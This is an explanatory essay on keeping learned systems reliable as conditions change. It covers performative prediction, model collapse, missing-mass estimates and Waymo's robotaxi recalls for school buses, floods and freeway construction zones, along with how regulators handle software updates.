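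A stable model may not have the lowest error. In their simplest example, a forecaster predicts the probability of heads for two coins, labelled $X=1$ and $X=-1$. Her forecast is $\tfrac12+\theta X$, and the true probability, $\tfrac12+\mu X+b\theta X$, depends partly on that forecast. Retraining replaces $\theta$ with $\mu+b\theta$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $b=0.25$, $\theta$ goes from 0.2 to 0.25 to 0.2625 and approaches 0.267, where the forecasts match the frequencies they cause and her expected squared error is 0.179. With $\theta=0.4$, the error would fall to 0.170 because more extreme forecasts make the coins more predictable, even though she would forecast 90% for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. A bank could similarly improve its accuracy by charging weak applicants so much that nearly all of them default, so low error isn't always a sensible goal when predictions are performative.

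Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers what happens when the model's influence is strong. Suppose a video site predicts how long people will watch each video $x$ and displays the ones with high predictions more prominently. The average time watched is $s(x)+\beta f_t(x)$, where $s(x)$ reflects the quality of the video, $f_t(x)$ is the current prediction and $\beta$ is its influence. With a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, retraining gives

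$$f_{t+1}(x)=\frac{s(x)+\beta f_t(x)}{1+\delta}.$$

Each round multiplies the first model's influence by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so that influence shrinks if the factor is between −1 and 1. With $\beta=0.9$ and no penalty, a tenth of it remains after about 22 rounds. With $\beta=1.5$ and no penalty, the predictions grow without limit, but a penalty of $\delta=1$ makes them converge to $2s(x)$. The scale of the predictions depends on the penalty, but the ranking of the videos follows their quality.

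That result holds only if the influence is the same for every video. If two videos are equally good but $\beta$ is 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other, the unpenalised predictions converge to $10s$ and $5s$, and retraining preserves the unfair difference. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data and that there is no sampling error. A bank that stops lending to some group gets no more repayment records from it, so the bank's own decisions make the group an absent regime.

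### Training on a model's own output

Language models now generate some of the text that later models learn from. Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on generated data deteriorate. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this deterioration, called model collapse, mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real distribution.

Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one real case in a thousand is of some unusual kind, and each model trains on a thousand samples from its predecessor and reproduces the frequencies it finds there. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no such case. If it contains none, the next model gives that kind probability zero, and no later model can recover it. After five generations, the chance that the unusual kind has disappeared is about 73%. Repeated training can therefore turn a rare regime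 into an absent one even though the world has not changed. Real language models don't simply copy frequencies, so these numbers are only an illustration.

In Shumailov's scenario of pure recursion, generated data replace the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that this is the wrong thing to worry about, because people can keep the original data and add the generated data to it. In its experiments, models trained on the growing mixture did not collapse. In the example above, the unusual case would stay in the original file, so its share of the mixture might fall but could not reach zero. However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on the accumulated mixture still ends up worse than one trained on real data alone, because so much of the mixture is synthetic.

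New real data also help. In Hardt's theory of retraining, if a tenth of each new training set is real and the rest comes from the latest model, the initial model's error shrinks by 10% a round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers also keep all the text generated in earlier rounds, the error shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$ after $t$ rounds and takes about a thousand rounds to halve. The theory leaves out sampling error, so in it a model trained only on its own output never changes. It therefore describes how fast real data correct an existing error, but not how fast rare cases vanish.

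Keeping the original data in the training set preserves the information they contain, but they can't cover conditions that arose later. To cover those, developers need recent text or measurements that a model did not produce, and on the web these are increasingly mixed with model-generated text.

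## Can gathering data as new conditions are met keep a deployed system reliable?

Companies usually can't wait until their data covers every situation before deploying a learned system in public. They deploy it, record the cases it handles badly, add those cases to the data, and update the software. Whether this makes the system reliable depends on how many kinds of failure have yet to appear, how much harm each does before the update arrives, and whether the update fixes it.

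### How fast do unseen situations run out?

The missing mass is the probability that the next case is of a kind never yet observed. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a robotaxi company has records of $n$ trips and labels each one with the most unusual situation the car met, such as a fallen tree or a marching band. If $N_1$ of these kinds occur exactly once in the records, then

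$$\text{missing mass}\approx\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If we remove one trip at random from the records, its kind is missing from the remaining trips only if it occurred just once, which has probability $N_1/n$. The next trip relates to the full records in almost the same way as the removed trip relates to the rest, so the probability that its kind is new is about $N_1/n$.

If 2,000 kinds of event each appear exactly once in a record of a million trips, the estimated missing mass, which is the chance that the next trip brings a kind not yet recorded, is 0.2%. At half a million trips a week, the company should expect about 1,000 trips a week with something new. Most of these will probably be harmless, because a car can drive past a marching band without recognizing it. The estimate also depends on the labels, since a company that puts all roadworks into one category will have fewer kinds that occur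 once than a company that distinguishes cones from barriers. It holds only while trips come from the same distribution, so records from Phoenix are little use for estimating the missing mass in Atlanta.

How quickly the missing mass shrinks depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how the probability is spread over the rare kinds. Suppose the $k$-th commonest kind has probability $C/k^2$, where $C\approx 0.61$ makes the probabilities add up to one. After $n$ trips, the company has typically met the kinds it expected to see at least once, which are those with $nC/k^2>1$, or $k<\sqrt{Cn}$. The rest have a total probability of about

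$$\sum_{k>\sqrt{Cn}}\frac{C}{k^2}\approx\frac{C}{\sqrt{Cn}}=\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

A hundredfold increase in data therefore cuts the missing mass only tenfold. (A more exact calculation gives a missing mass of $0.69/\sqrt n$.) If each kind were instead half as common as the one before, the missing mass would be about $1.44/n$, and the same increase in data would cut it a hundredfold. The table shows the chance that the next trip brings a new kind.

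| Trips on record | Each kind half as common as the last | Probability proportional to $1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 145 |
| 1 million | 1 in 690,000 | 1 in 1,450 |
| 100 million | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 14,500 |

With the heavy tail and half a million trips a week, going from a million trips to 100 million takes nearly four years, and the company still meets about 35 new kinds a week by then. Cutting that to three or four a week would take almost 400 years. Progress is slower with an even heavier tail. If the probabilities fall as $1/k^{1.5}$, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the missing mass less than fivefold.

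A larger fleet collects data faster, but it also meets more new conditions. Under the $1/k^2$ law, the number of kinds of condition met grows with $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of trips, so a fleet four times as large meets twice as many new kinds in its first year. These are spread over four times as many trips, so each trip is safer on average.

### What a clean record can prove

After an update, the company wants to know whether it fixed the problem. If the system handles $n$ independent cases without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. This rule of three comes from setting the probability of no failures, $(1-p)^n$, equal to 5%, where $p$ is the failure rate, which gives $p\approx 3/n$. Three hundred encounters with a school bus without a failure therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of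 one in a thousand.

Testing for rare and severe failures requires a very large amount of data. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans died in road accidents at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a lower death rate, they would have to drive $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

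These figures assume that the system stays the same, but a company may keep updating it. Miles driven with last year's software count as evidence about this year's only if the update made nothing worse. If a version stays on the road for nine weeks and the fleet drives 2 million miles a week, it covers 18 million miles. Driving that far without a failure rules out failure rates above one in 6 million miles, whereas human drivers have about one death per 92 million miles.

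### School buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offers the most detailed public record of this approach. It owns its whole fleet, updates the software remotely, and must report safety defects to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Drivers in all 50 US states must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a Waymo software update released on 20 August. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The update changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour, and with the new predictions it sometimes treated the waiting car as an obstacle to the bus and moved it on.

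Waymo's monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the behavior in October. The correction had reached all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks after the first case, and no car had hit anyone.

But the violations continued. The Austin school district had recorded 20 for the school year by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). It recorded four more between 11 December and 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). The average was about 1.3 a week up to the start of December, followed by four in the next six weeks, which included school holidays. These numbers are too small to tell whether the correction lowered the rate.

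The August release may not explain all the earlier cases either. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reported that Atlanta schools had recorded six cases since May, and Waymo dates the first event the release caused to late September. Any case before then must have had another cause, which correcting the August release would not necessarily remove.

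The Austin case of 12 January certainly had a different one. It is the subject of NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to one of Waymo's remote assistants, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. So the car noticed that it was unsure and handed the question to a person, as designers of fallbacks would wish, and the person got it wrong. (Five human drivers passed the same bus while it stood there.)

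Waymo then followed the data-gathering approach. It told FOX 7 that it had met with the Austin district to jointly collect data on "various light patterns and conditions", and that its performance had improved materially since the software update. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo did not do so.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when the correction was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). If that holds up, the problem went away about four months after the announced fix. The joint data may have helped, but so may later software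 changes or better instructions to remote staff. The query is not a finding, and the NTSB's preliminary report did not determine the probable cause.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and drove in. The flood swept the car into a creek. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reacted the same day and later recalled all 3,791 of its driverless cars.

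As an immediate remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operating domain, the set of conditions in which the system is permitted to run. It used weather rules and map changes to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. This did not make the cars any better at handling water, and Waymo was still working on a final remedy.

This kind of rule depends on someone knowing about the flood in advance. AccuWeather's *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month* (2026) reports that on 20 May, more than four inches of rain fell on part of Atlanta in two hours and more than one Waymo got stuck. One of them drove into flooded streets several times with a newspaper reporter on board. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car* reports Waymo's explanation that the water arrived before any official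 flood warning and before its own triggers took effect. Waymo then temporarily suspended service in six southern cities.

Better warning did not prevent failures either. In November, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, but two cars were still disabled or blocking traffic at flooded spots before the company paused the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). These were city streets, so the fault may not have been the one that led to the April recall.

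A car that refuses to enter any water would also cause problems. In early May, a Waymo stopped in front of water on an Austin street and blocked its lane while human drivers drove through the next lane without difficulty, witnesses told FOX 7 (*Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). To avoid dangerous water but drive through safe water, the system has to estimate depth and current from the water's surface, and a company can hardly collect many examples of cars that misjudged them.

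### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025, and it expected some of what followed. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that on freeways "the edge cases are different", and its engineering director, Pierre Kreitmann, gave construction and police activity as examples (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

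In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it gave the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the system failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo stopped freeway rides, updated the software in the second half of June and resumed on 25 June.

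Waymo's next filing lists eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered a closed construction zone south of San Francisco, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, noting that these incidents came after the corrective actions that had followed those in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere and filed a new recall, for which it did not yet have a remedy.

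Everyone involved knew about construction zones, so these situations were new only under a finer classification, which would count a ramp sign in Phoenix and a gap between cones near San Francisco as separate kinds. Fixing the first problem did not fix the second. In practice, a heavy tail means that the company fixes one failure and then meets a related one.

### A fleet that fails together

Seven cars made the same mistake on 18 May. Cars that run the same software will often respond alike to the same scene, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, we can't infer much about what the next driver will do. Many cars can therefore meet a new condition at about the same time and make the same mistake, before anyone has had time to learn from it.

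The same thing happened in San Francisco in 2025, when a power cut caused Waymo cars to stop in the middle of the street. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) mentions this and a failure in China, where at least a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic. A hundred stalled cars can block roads that ambulances and fire engines need, and each car may be following a rule that looked safe when engineers tested it on one car.

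### What the record says about the method

The table compares Waymo's main cases and adds two others. In the first, Waymo cars hit gates and chains across the road in at least seven low-speed crashes between 2022 and 2024, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. In the second, a car crashed on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. An officer had signalled the car to stop, but it moved off after passing vehicles hid the officer from its sensors.

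| Failure | From first known case to completed change | From change to next known case |
|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains | two years or more | none reported |
| School buses | 56 days | 14 days or less |
| Flooded roads | same day (restriction only) | 30 days |
| Freeway construction | 79 days | about three months |
| Police directing traffic | 182 days | too early to tell |

The method worked best on gates and chains. These are stationary, the crashes happened at low speed, and Waymo's later recalls concern other faults. The last row provides almost no evidence about the method, because the update was not complete until November 2026.

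These cases are better evidence about fixing failures as they turn up than about gathering data, because nobody has established that missing training data caused any of them. In the flood case, the system detected the water, but its decision to continue was wrong. The school bus failures came from a change in one part of the software that disturbed another and, in one case, from a human's answer. Failing to recognise a construction zone sounds more like a gap in the training data, but Waymo's filing lists that failure as only one of two possible reasons. The recall filings describe what each update achieved, but not how much it relied on retraining and how much on hand-written rules.

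The list of failures is also a biased sample, much like a benchmark that includes only datasets with large drops in accuracy. It comes from recalls and news stories, which cover only problems that became public. If Waymo quietly fixed a hundred others before they led to a citation, the list would include none of them.

### How safe is the fleet on average?

By its own figures, Waymo is much safer than human drivers. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians in the cities where it operates (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). By November 2026, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

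NPR reports that outside analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which shows Waymo's crashes per million miles falling. This analysis compares Waymo with its own past record, not with human drivers. The newspaper adds that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars, which is consistent with a growing fleet whose crash rate per mile is falling.

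This evidence doesn't settle whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. By May 2026, Waymo had data on 170 million driverless miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet as dangerous as the average American driver would cause about 1.9 deaths on average over that distance, and would have a 16% chance of causing none. Serious injuries are more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger.

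A good average is also compatible with doing badly in rare conditions. Suppose the fleet has 90% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in 99.9% of its driving, and twenty times as many in the remaining 0.1%. Relative to human drivers, its overall rate is

$$0.999\times 0.1+0.001\times 20\approx 0.12,$$

or 88% fewer serious crashes. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an average driver should care about the 88%. A regulator can ask for more, because a company that keeps its cars out of the bad 0.1% gets the total down to 90% fewer at very little cost in trips. That is roughly what California did when it closed the freeways to Waymo and left the surface streets open. (Freeways are of course a much larger share of driving than that.)

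### How regulators handle updates

A regulator that approves a product once has a problem if the product changes every few weeks. American regulators avoid this problem because they don't approve vehicle software. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes when a defect appears. A software recall is therefore mostly a record of a repair already made. Waymo had corrected the fault involving gates and chains in all its cars by December 2024 and filed the recall in May 2025. This system lets a company repair a dangerous fault within hours, as Waymo tried to do in April, but regulators check late whether the repair worked. NHTSA opened its query into the school bus correction almost a year after Waymo had declared it complete.

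The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before sale, takes nearly the opposite approach. Normally a significant change to a device needs a new application. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, give a protocol for making them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the model, test it and release it. For example, the maker of software that reads chest scans might plan to retrain it for each new type of scanner and release the new version only if it finds as many tumours on the old scanners as before. If the FDA authorises the plan, updates that follow it need no further application.

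The arrangement makes the manufacturer define a successful update before it has one to defend. But it works only for changes that someone foresaw. Such a plan can cover a new scanner but probably not a new disease that looks like an old one on the scan, so that change would have to take the slow route.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates high-risk systems, including many medical devices and systems that decide on credit or employment. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate degree throughout their lifetime. If a system continues to learn in use, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as happens when a bank retrains on the results of its own lending. Like the FDA, the Act is more lenient toward changes that the developer specified in advance, which do not require a new conformity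 assessment. The Act mostly leaves cars to existing vehicle law.

### When does the approach work?

How much harm a new condition does before the developers have dealt with it can be put into a simple formula. Suppose the fleet meets the condition $a$ times a week and fails in a share $e$ of these encounters. The developers need $n$ encounters to notice and understand the problem, and then $U$ weeks to prepare, test and deploy an update. The number of failures before the update is about

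$$e\,(n+aU).$$

If a fleet meets a new condition 50 times a week and fails in 10% of those encounters, and the company needs 30 encounters to notice the problem and another eight weeks to update the cars, there will be 43 failures. Doubling the fleet halves the time it takes to notice the problem but raises the number of failures to 83, because twice as many cars meet the condition before the update arrives. If the company instead keeps its cars out of the condition as soon as it notices the problem, there are only three failures. It then has to suspend service in that condition, and it must be able to recognise the condition beforehand, which the flood rules in Atlanta fell short of doing.

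An update helps only if the condition outlasts the update cycle or returns later in much the same form. School buses run every school day, so a correction that takes eight weeks still prevents most of the year's violations, if it works. A flash flood is over in hours, so the update can only help with the next one. A stock market crisis that lasts fifty trading days may end before a retrained share-price model is ready, and the next crisis may be years away and different.

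The first failures must also be survivable. Waymo's car in San Antonio was empty. Had it carried passengers, the company would have obtained the same data, but no later improvement could have justified the harm to them. DAgger's guarantee also depends on the learner being able to recover from its mistakes. A company can sometimes create that condition. After the California ban, Waymo said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, who can take over before a mistake becomes a crash. This costs much more per mile, and when the distribution of conditions has a heavy tail, it takes very many miles to meet the ones that matter.

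For new data to help, someone has to find out promptly what the right answer was. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, and staff and police review the footage. Without that footage, there would be little record outside the company's own logs of a car that passed a bus and hit nobody. The answers also have to be correct. If Waymo had added the assistant's "No" of 12 January to its training data as the correct label, it would have taught the system that a bus with its stop arms out is not loading children.

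Finally, each update has to preserve old skills, which the August 2025 release failed to do. That failure came from a change in the prediction method, not necessarily from the forgetting seen in networks trained on new data alone. Developers can guard against both by running every new version through a library of recorded situations before release. By the rule of three, that library needs about 3,000 school bus encounters to have a 95% chance of catching a version that fails at one bus in a thousand. With only 300 encounters, the same version would pass without a failure 74% of the time. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the fault would cause several violations in the first week on the road.

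Recordings can't show how others would react to a system's new behavior. If a new version of a self-driving car's software brakes earlier or pulls out sooner than the old one did, the other road users in the recording don't respond to the change, so developers need a simulator to supply their reactions. The simulator is also a model fitted to past driving, so when the new version takes the car into situations missing from the recordings, the simulator lacks data on them just as the driving system does.
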